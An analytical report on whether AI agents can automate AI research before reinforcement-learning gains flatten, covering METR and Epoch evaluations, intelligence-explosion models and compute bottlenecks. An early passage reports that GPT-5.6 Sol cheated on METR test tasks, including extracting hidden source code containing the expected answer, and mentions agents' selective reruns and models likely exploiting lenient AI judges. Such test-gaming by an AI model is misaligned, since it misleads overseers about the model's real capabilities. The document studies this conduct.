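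These experiments all measure agents working alone. METR notes that people and agents together might do much better than either would alone, but its figures don't measure how much better.

### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research work, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

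METR could not support this with a reliable time horizon, because Sol cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it left those attempts out. The conclusion therefore rests on METR's overall judgement. METR (2026) also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its published summary. Still, later results from Kirgis and colleagues and from Epoch AI, which both included Sol, agree with METR's conclusion.

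### Whether RL could teach judgement

The agents most clearly lacked judgement about their own research, such as how much evidence is enough and when to abandon an approach. Longer reasoning has not given them this judgement so far. Kirgis and colleagues switched off Opus 4.8's reasoning in trial runs and saw worse writing and shallower reading, but the same main failures.

Training directly on research might work better, but it is expensive. Suppose a developer used 3,000 GPU-hours for each attempt, as in Epoch AI's test, and followed DeepSeek's pattern of 32 questions with 16 attempts each:

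32 × 16 × 3,000 ≈ 1.5 million GPU-hours per training step

That is about 15 times what DeepSeek used for all of R1-Zero's training. xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips would need nearly eight hours for one step, and about nine years for as many steps as R1-Zero took. Developers would have to use far fewer attempts or much smaller experiments, such as NanoGPT runs, which take only about a fifth of a GPU-hour each. But training on a problem with one clear score that takes little compute to measure mostly improves the kind of optimisation that agents already do fairly well.

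AI reviewers could provide a cheaper reward. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could drive quick progress through RL, and their reviewers recognised many of the papers' real faults. Both papers were bad, so the test didn't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. RL against a judge that lenient would teach a model to write papers that the judge accepts, even if the research is bad. The cheating by Sol and the selective reruns in Epoch AI's test suggest that current models would exploit such weaknesses.

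RL can also narrow the range of ideas a model tries. Stash's *RSI for ML research itself*, a digest of conference papers, describes an experiment that trained a model on the results of its own research ideas. At the start, 51 of 128 sampled ideas were versions of two standard solutions, and after 68 rounds, 119 were. In the same project, a search method that kept and varied the most successful ideas beat human experts on two well-defined problems. Automated research can therefore advance where results are easy to score. More reasoning RL will probably extend that kind of work well before it produces an agent that can run an open-ended project alone.

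### How soon newer models could overturn the results

Results on scorable tasks go out of date within months. In Prime Intellect's runs, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, and its successor, Opus 5, closed 54%. Stash reports that the best agent score on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can improve small language models, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in six months, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' developers.

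There is some sign that AI agents are getting better at whole projects too. In January, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reported four attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. By the summer, the agents in the shadow evaluations got through both stages, but their research wasn't good enough. The two studies used different models and software, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

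Nobody has yet measured the trend in judgement properly. The newer models Epoch AI tested had probably seen the answer, so their scores cannot be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Shadow evaluations avoid this problem by using new unpublished papers each time, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sol. Because papers differ in difficulty, a clear trend will need more than a few repetitions, and each one takes experts several days.

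Evidence from November suggests that AI agents still fall short of human researchers. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), specialists at OpenAI credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one pretraining specialist said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

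Full automation therefore had not arrived by autumn 2026, and the tests don't show whether it is one year away or ten. Much depends on how far AI research relies on open-ended projects. Members of the shadow evaluation team argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents can speed up narrow work such as making models more efficient, but that this won't produce explosive progress. If Greenblatt is right that much of today's progress comes from fairly routine research, agents could take over most of the work behind that progress and still fail a shadow evaluation.

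## The argument that automation first makes the RL runway irrelevant

By autumn 2026, AI agents still could not run an open-ended research project alone. If later agents learn to do so before the gains from reasoning RL flatten, some forecasters expect the flattening to matter very little. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI systems reach full automation of AI R&D while RL is still bringing fast gains.
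2. The automated researchers find new methods faster than the old ones run out.
3. The limits of today's RL therefore stop setting the pace of AI progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues along these lines in the project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He thinks two weaknesses of today's models could be real obstacles: they do not keep learning as they work, and they need far more data than people do. But he finds it plausible that much larger versions of today's systems could still automate all or nearly all of AI R&D if developers trained them by RL on a far wider range of tasks, including many much longer ones. He expects that once research speeds up, new methods will soon fix both weaknesses.

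Kokotajlo's route to full automation therefore requires much more RL. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's runway will end around the end of 2026. Writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, after nearly doubling his estimate. RL compute may well stop growing faster than total compute before AI automates AI research. The argument's first step could still hold in a looser sense if each further increase in RL compute kept bringing good returns.

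### How the AI Futures model works

In the AI Futures model, software progress depends on three things. Coding labour determines how quickly a company can set up its experiments, experiment compute limits how many it can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. Better software lets the company train more capable AI systems on the same chips. Those systems code better and have better research taste, so they improve the software further.

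The model follows this loop through a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste as well, which completes the automation of AI R&D |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and its median researcher |
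| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Equal or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

After full automation, extra coding labour helps less and less because the company lacks the chips to run all the experiments it could code. Research taste then matters most. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips or coding. The developers call this a taste-only singularity.

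In the model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only factor. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in the project's earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. These figures use the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers.

Growth in compute and further gains in coding also speed up progress, so it can be fast without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. His own estimates are 30% and 60%. He expects automated researchers to turn to work that needs less compute, and he notes that the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

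Early automation also tends to come with a stronger loop. Among simulations in which AI takes over coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share in all simulations. So if automation arrives before the gains flatten, the rest of the argument is also more likely to hold. The developers partly built this link into the model by assuming that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is right. He suspects that late automation could be followed by extremely fast progress, because companies would have far more chips by then.

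*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doesn't represent RL compute separately. It forecasts when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, so RL affects the forecast through the slope of that trend. Kokotajlo thinks the rapid scaling of RL is a very plausible reason why horizons have grown faster since 2024. He expects growth to fall back towards its long-run average as RL comes to dominate training compute. When he assumed steady exponential growth, using the faster recent rate brought the forecast forward by four years.

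Once the automated coder arrives, time horizons no longer affect the forecast. Progress then depends mainly on taste, experiment compute and how hard new ideas are to find. The developers estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various measures. If some of those gains came from scaling up RL, taste might improve more slowly once RL flattened, and the model would not capture that slowdown. The RL runway therefore stops mattering after automation partly because the developers left it out of the model.

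### When progress accelerates and when it fades

The research organisation Forethought summarises the feedback loop with one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r with a toy example. A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easiest improvements are gone, but the company now has twice as many researchers to write them. If each doubling takes m times as much work as the last, then in the long run

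r = 1 ÷ log₂(m)

The table extends the example to five doublings for three values of m.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Work triples each time (r = 0.63) | Work doubles (r = 1) | Work grows by half (r = 1.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
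| 4 | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |
| 5 | 16 | 162 papers, 10.1 months | 32 papers, 2 months | 10.1 papers, 0.6 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the work needed, and fades when r is below 1. In the last column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but nobody knows how much progress would happen first.

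Full automation would matter even if r were below 1. Davidson estimates in *Speed-up calculator* that it would still make software progress about 3.3 times faster if compute kept growing.

### Forethought's estimates

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement in software. For image recognition, Epoch AI found a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these fields is much like research on language models.

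*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods, including those behind o1, bring further gains | 4 |
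| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They treat values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1. But most of the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and several are little more than guesses.

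The adjustment for post-training multiplies r by about 1.45. Without it, and with the other adjustments kept in proportion, the final median would be about 0.8, and progress would more likely fade than accelerate. Some recent post-training gains came from scaling up RL compute from a tiny starting amount. Automated researchers could not repeat that with a fixed stock of chips if RL already took up half of the training time. Davidson and Houlden say that post-training may have strongly diminishing returns unless the underlying pretrained model improves. A slowdown in RL gains could therefore weaken the feedback loop that this argument relies on.

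To find out how far an explosion would go, they simulated software progress after full automation, with compute held constant. They define full automation as AI that affects progress as much as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster. By their estimate, this would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Each doubling time then follows from the last:

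next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and its median is 0.3. It is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and share the same chips. The simulation lowers r with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of it happening within a year | Within four months |
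|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-3.5 and o3. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to growth in compute, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to produce three years of progress overall.

The 60% depends less on a runaway loop than it might seem. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. With every parameter at its median, the formula gives about 26 doublings in the first year, or a little over three years of overall progress. Most of that gain comes from the initial jump to 8 times the old pace. Progress then accelerates for less than three months, to a little over 9 times the old pace, before r falls below 1 and progress slows. Ten years of progress in one year would require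 a stronger loop that also lasts longer.

The simulation leaves out the possibility that today's methods stop yielding progress soon after full automation, and the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically better approach. Both matter because the argument's middle step is the prediction that new methods will arrive before the old ones run out. In the simulation, progress continues smoothly and companies never pause to check whether their systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and CSET reports that the experts at its workshop on automated AI R&D reached no consensus on how much automation would speed up progress.

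### Experiments need chips

A common objection to the argument is that automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same chips.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports how five researchers from AI companies assessed a scenario with 900 times as much research labour, from 30 copies of each researcher working 30 times faster. They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but when asked directly about the overall speed-up, their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5.

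The simple economic model used by Davidson and Houlden also includes this bottleneck. Thinking 30 times faster speeds up software progress only 5.5 times, and having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8 times. Together that makes about 15, a small fraction of 900. The formula behind these figures is

research input = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Under this formula, with compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research input by ten, however much labour there already is. Limited compute slows research but never caps it. If every idea needed a test of a fixed size, there would be a cap, and a company whose chips were all busy could gain from more labour only by choosing better ideas to test. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the choice of formula matters.

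AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a thought experiment in reply. It compares an ordinary AI company with one whose staff are less able, a fifth as numerous and have a fiftieth of the working time. Most people would expect the slow company to make far less progress, and the essay suggests at least ten times less. An automated company would be the opposite case, with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each working 50 times faster than a person. Anyone who expects the slow company to do much worse than the ordinary one should therefore expect the automated company to do much better. The essay's best guess is a speed-up of about 20 times.

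But the comparison may not work equally well in both directions. Companies hire staff to suit the chips they have, so chips would stand idle if most of the staff left, but a huge number of extra researchers might have to wait for chips. The thought experiment is a good reason to think labour matters more than a little, but it is weak evidence for a factor of 20.

Some evidence suggests that compute is a moderate constraint. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind. That helps less with the most important experiments, which Davidson and Houlden think take about as much compute as training a leading model.

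Limited compute would therefore probably slow progress after automation without making today's RL the limit again. How much it slows progress depends on the agents' research taste. Thousands of copies of an agent that drops ideas too quickly, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, would use up the available compute faster without judging the results any better.

### Other abilities need data from the world

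In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the assumption that AI would surpass people in every field soon after AI research was automated. He argues that an AI system can get good at solving problems only if it has a source of problems, and that the only source is long and difficult engagement with the real world. Automated researchers inside a data centre would lack that experience, however good their algorithms were.

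One reply is that AI companies could gather the experience in many places at once. Kokotajlo suggests that a company might make up for how much data each model needs by learning from all the agents it has deployed. The company could also turn the problems those agents encountered into new RL tasks and train on them quickly. Better algorithms might reduce how much experience is needed.

Running many agents in parallel does not shorten a process whose steps must happen in sequence. A million agents would still need five years to learn the five-year results of a medical treatment. But AI research gets most of its data from experiments on computers, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to AI speeding up AI research. Such delays would limit how quickly that progress carries over to medicine, engineering or business.

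Both economic models are weak on this point. The AI Futures developers call their step from research ability to general ability very rough. Their model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland expects AI to take over coding later than the model predicts, partly because data might be a bottleneck. RL is also one of the main ways developers now teach models skills in new fields. Unless automated researchers found a better way, the returns to RL would still affect how fast AI improved outside research.

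### Learning new skills may still take another round of RL

A further objection is that RL might still determine how fast progress goes, even within AI research. *Sparks of RSI?* describes RL with checkable rewards as the only method that currently trains a wide variety of deep skills in language models. A finished model can reason very quickly, but only with the skills it already has. Adding new skills requires training the next version, which takes considerable time even if AI systems do all the work.

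Suppose a breakthrough depends on ten new skills, each building on the one before. People who need two months to learn each skill will take 20 months. If models need a new version to learn each skill, and each version takes three months, they will take 30 months, however fast they think between versions.

Such models could still be very fast at routine research, like trying variations on known methods. But routine research would soon use up the easy improvements, and progress would slow when compute stopped growing quickly, much as it would have without automation. The models might discover a way to learn faster, which could set off an explosion at any time. The objection is only that full automation would not make this discovery predictable.

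Greenblatt answers that AI with this weakness would not have fully automated AI R&D. It might do 98% or 99% of the work within today's approach, but people would still have to find the new methods. He also thinks that AI able to do all the work within today's approach would have to be at least reasonably good at finding significant advances. He expects today's approach, pushed to its limit, to produce abilities so extreme that AI could use them to move beyond that approach.

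This does not fully answer the objection, which accepts that AI does all the work and questions only how fast it learns. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Davidson and Houlden define full automation by its effect on the pace of progress, so AI that learned too slowly to have that effect would not qualify. If full automation means only that companies no longer need human researchers, it could come before the gains from RL flatten, and progress could still depend on RL.

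Davidson and Houlden also tested the effect of the time it takes to train each new model. They assumed that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that developers would use some of their efficiency gains to achieve this. An eightfold gain in efficiency, for instance, would cut a three-month training run to about 11 days on the same chips if the developer used all of it to save time. Under these assumptions, the chance of making three years of progress in one year changed by only about a percentage point.

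Shorter training runs would weaken the slow-learning objection considerably. In the example with ten skills, the models would finish in under four months. But RL on long research tasks also takes time because the agents have to finish each task and wait for their experiments to produce results. More efficient software would shorten only part of that time. The models would also have to find the efficiency gains with the skills they already had.

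*Sparks of RSI?* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same dependence on RL. It considers automating routine AI R&D the most plausible near-term path to recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself), because RL can train models to do this work. Applying RL to new skills is itself part of routine AI R&D, so AI systems might eventually write the training problems and run the training themselves. Each round of training could then be shorter and cover more skills. If the returns to RL then flattened, the automated researchers would learn more slowly too, until they found another way to learn.

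## What full automation would do without a runaway loop

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance of a software intelligence explosion after full automation, in which the software loop alone sustains accelerating progress, at about 50%, leaving aside any human decision to slow it down. They treat the size of the initial speed-up as a separate question. A company could replace all its researchers with AI and see progress jump to several times its old pace, but that pace could then level off or fall.

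Greenblatt expects much faster progress than today's even without a runaway loop, for two reasons. A company gets a one-time gain when it replaces its small human research staff with a huge and very fast automated one. It also gets a continuing gain, because new chips can then run more researchers as well as more experiments.

### The jump in the first year

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed thought this much labour could get more out of limited chips by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales, and favouring improvements that need no large training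 run, such as better software around a finished model.

Davidson and Houlden's formula for doubling times shows how much progress such a jump could produce without a runaway. If software had been doubling every three months, as their figures imply, and full automation made software progress 8 times faster at first, their median, the first doubling would take about 11 days. The table holds the feedback strength constant for a year and p at 0.3. The last column counts software as half of AI progress and adds half a year for the usual growth in compute.

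| Feedback strength with chips fixed | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year | Software progress at the old pace | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same length | 32 | 8 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 19 | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 23% longer | 10 | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |

Greenblatt initially estimated several years of progress in the first year too, but he lowered his estimate because the model he was using seemed to go straight from no automation to full automation. In practice, weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and made many of the easier improvements. When he counted only the gain over the AI systems of eight months earlier, he got about 2.5 years of progress. The same correction changes the results in the table. If the jump is 4 times instead of 8, a feedback strength of 0.8 gives 12 doublings and about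 2 years of overall progress.

Today's pace of progress may already include part of the gain from automation. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. A company that had already doubled its pace this way would have less left to gain from automating the rest.

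As a check, Greenblatt looked at a trajectory in the AI Futures model that barely misses a runaway. In it, AI advances by a little over two years of progress in the year after full automation. So it takes slightly less than a year to go from AI that can do all AI research to AI that equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Over the same year, the research speed-up in this trajectory rises from 24 to 270. This is consistent with two years of progress because the speed-up compares AI-assisted research with what people could do alone at the same moment. By then, the remaining improvements are so hard to find that people alone would make very slow progress, so a speed-up of 24 means less than 24 times today's pace.

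Greenblatt suspects that the AI Futures model somewhat underestimates the jump. Outside coding, the model effectively omits how many AI researchers there are and how fast they think, and it leaves out any shift towards research that needs much labour and little compute. Either way, the trajectory is a reason not to use a runaway loop to distinguish fast progress from slow. Greenblatt and Mallen prefer to ask whether a leading developer could build AI powerful enough to take over without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold.

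### The pace after the jump

The continuing gain depends on how quickly research labour grows. Greenblatt estimates that AI companies' compute has grown about fourfold a year and their staff about threefold. But new staff take time to train, good candidates become scarcer, and large teams are harder to coordinate, so he estimates that a year's hiring helps about as much as making the existing staff 1.3 times faster. After automation, four times as much compute could run about four times as many AI researchers, or the same number at least twice as fast.

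Davidson, who credits Greenblatt with the point, built his speed-up calculator to estimate the resulting pace. The reasoning starts from the formula in Davidson and Houlden's model, but lets labour's share α vary instead of fixing it at ½:

research input = labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

Let g stand for growth, measured in doublings a year, and r for the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles. While people do the research,

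g_software = r × (α × g_labour + (1 − α) × g_compute)

After full automation, AI supplies the labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this labour as compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Labour therefore grows for two reasons, more compute and better software. If g_new is the part that comes from compute, then

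g_software = r × (α × (g_new + g_software) + (1 − α) × g_compute)

Software growth now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives

g_software = r × (α × g_new + (1 − α) × g_compute) ÷ (1 − αr)

The feedback loop therefore multiplies growth by 1/(1 − αr). If αr is ½, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to the research workforce, which produces a further improvement of about half a percent, then a quarter, and so on. These improvements add up to 2%, twice the original. If αr is ⅔, they add up to three times the original.

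Two examples from the discussion of Greenblatt's argument show how full automation affects the pace of progress. Both set α at ½ and assume that labour and compute grew equally fast before automation. After automation, growth in compute alone expands labour twice as fast as hiring did. In the table, labour and compute each doubled once a year before automation.

| | αr = ½ | αr = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
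| Software doublings a year before automation | 1 | 1.33 |
| Gain from faster growth in labour | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Gain from the feedback loop | 2 times | 3 times |
| Software doublings a year after automation | 3 | 6 |
| Speed-up of software progress | 3 times | 4.5 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress overall | 2 times | 2.75 times |

The last row is lower because the other half of AI progress comes from growth in compute, which does not speed up. In the second example, half of progress goes 4.5 times as fast and half stays at the old pace, so overall progress is 2.75 times as fast.

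Davidson estimates a 3.3-fold speed-up in software, using his own quick guesses for the inputs. That comes to a 2.1-fold speed-up overall, close to the weaker example. His calculator also allows for more training compute making each AI researcher more productive.

Davidson's multiplier of 2.1 and Greenblatt's 2.5 years measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. The multiplier gives the pace at which progress settles if compute keeps growing steadily, while Greenblatt's figure covers the first year and includes the jump. In this kind of model, the jump fades as ideas get harder to find, so later years would bring less progress.

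Without growing compute, progress would not settle at a steady pace. Ord gives the example of a weak loop in which software grows with the square of time. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress continues but keeps slowing. He adds that such models describe growth in the amount of AI labour and are something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

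### Why an r above 1 need not mean a runaway

Progress does not run away in the second example, even though r is 1.33, because r in this formula measures the return to labour and compute together, and automation increases only labour. A runaway requires αr to be above 1, so if α is ½, r must be above 2. In the earlier rule that progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, r measures the return to extra labour with a fixed stock of chips, which corresponds to αr here.

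Confusing the return to labour alone with the return to labour and compute together can reverse a forecast. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They treat r as the return to labour after full automation, so these values imply a runaway, with progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slows it. If the same numbers measured the return to labour and compute together, and labour's share, α, were a half, αr would be between 0.6 and 0.95. The feedback loop would then multiply growth by between 2.5 and 20, without a runaway.

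That last range is wide because the formula is very sensitive to small errors in αr when αr is close to 1. At the sceptical end, Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that puts αr at 0.1 to 0.2, feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the pace.

### If chips cannot be replaced by labour

The multiplier also depends on labour keeping a constant share in research, which means that scarce chips slow research but never cap it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which labour is a poorer substitute for chips:

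research input = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 today. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. With that value, as labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and research input approaches (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's level. Software progress could therefore never be more than about six times as fast as it is now, and it would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

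The long-run effect is more severe than the cap. Once labour is abundant, adding more of it barely helps, so its effective share α falls towards zero and the multiplier falls towards 1. Research input can then grow only as fast as compute. If labour and compute had been growing equally fast before automation, software progress would eventually return to its old pace, though the company would keep the software it gained during the jump.

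Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, where researchers can redesign an experiment to need fewer chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers already make some predictions from very small ones, and automated researchers might look for better prediction methods among their first projects.

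### A multiplier on a slower base

Every speed-up given so far multiplies a base rate of progress. Greenblatt cautions that compute may be growing much more slowly by the time AI automates AI R&D, so the same multiplier would produce less progress. This may matter more than the exact value of αr in determining whether AI research is automated before the gains from reinforcement learning slow down.

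Suppose that when full automation arrives, compute and human research labour are each growing half as fast as today, and progress has slowed to half its present pace. The table shows the pace that progress settles at once the jump has faded, as a multiple of today's pace.

| | Today's base rate | Base rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1 | 0.5 |
| αr = ½ | 2 | 1 |
| Davidson's inputs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
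| αr = ⅔ | 2.75 | 1.4 |

In the second row, progress slows, and full automation of AI research only brings it back to its current pace.

If companies kept hiring at the old rate while compute growth halved, progress before automation would fall less, to about 0.63 in the last row's example. Progress after automation would still be 1.4, because AI labour depends on chips, not hiring, so the speed-up would be 2.2 times instead of 2.75. Slower compute growth reduces progress more at an automated company than at one that still relies on people.

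Separately from any slowdown in the growth of total compute, the end of fast gains from reasoning RL could lower r, which would reduce the multiplier as well as the base. Suppose r was 1.33 during the fast gains, and a quarter of software gains disappear when they end. Then r falls to 1 and αr falls from ⅔ to ½. Software progress is a quarter slower before automation, but half as fast after it, at three doublings a year instead of six, because the loop has weakened too. Overall progress settles at 1.6 times today's pace instead of 2.75. If growth in compute has also halved, it settles at 0.8 times today's pace, even with every researcher automated.

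The first year would still be fast if software had been doubling every six months before automation instead of every three. With the same 8-fold jump and feedback strength of 0.8, software would double 12 times that year. That equals about 1.8 years of overall progress at today's pace, compared with 2.9 years if software had been doubling every three months. Greenblatt thinks slower compute growth might also modestly change the size of the jump, because the jump depends on how thoroughly researchers have already worked through the ideas they can test on the chips they have.

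Greenblatt thinks full automation before 2029 is unlikely, and Ord expects progress to slow from 2027. If both are right, full automation would probably come after progress had slowed, though neither says by how much.

Automation could also raise the base rate again. Davidson and Halperin's *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and loops that connect different fields of research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that the strengths of separate loops add up, so AI that designs and builds chips could make software progress accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak. They estimate a 75% chance of acceleration when chip technology is included and 90%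 when chip production is included as well. These loops are slower than the software loop because new chips typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

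## Whether today's partial automation is strong enough to compound

The gains from reasoning RL may flatten before AI can do all of AI research. The field would then depend on AI that does much of the research under human direction. This partial automation can still compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next models, if enough of each gain carries over to the next round.

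### Three effects multiplied together

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this loop into separate effects and estimate the strength of each. They ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no researchers or chips. They describe each effect by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates by itself if

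return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research, r, is how much more efficient algorithms become in the long run when total research effort rises. This is the same r that measured the return to labour and compute together under full automation. The effect of capability on research is how much effective research effort rises when a company's AI becomes more capable. The effect of algorithms on capability is how much more capable the AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient, which completes the loop. If any of these three falls to zero, the loop stops.

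Existing data give rough values for two of them. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. For capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much.

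With these values, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. A 15% gain per point roughly doubles research effort over 4.5 points, just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

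### The least certain link

Nobody has measured how much research effort rises with each point. In METR's summary, two of the paper's authors call this the most uncertain relationship in the model.

Cunningham and colleagues start their rough estimate in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, so the gain works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs. They conclude that it is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

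They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs chips too. In one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has that weight in research, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort only 1.6 times, or 3% per point, which would leave the loop about five times too weak to compound.

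However, the 9% gain per point is an average, and acceleration depends on the latest value. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those points would have added more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

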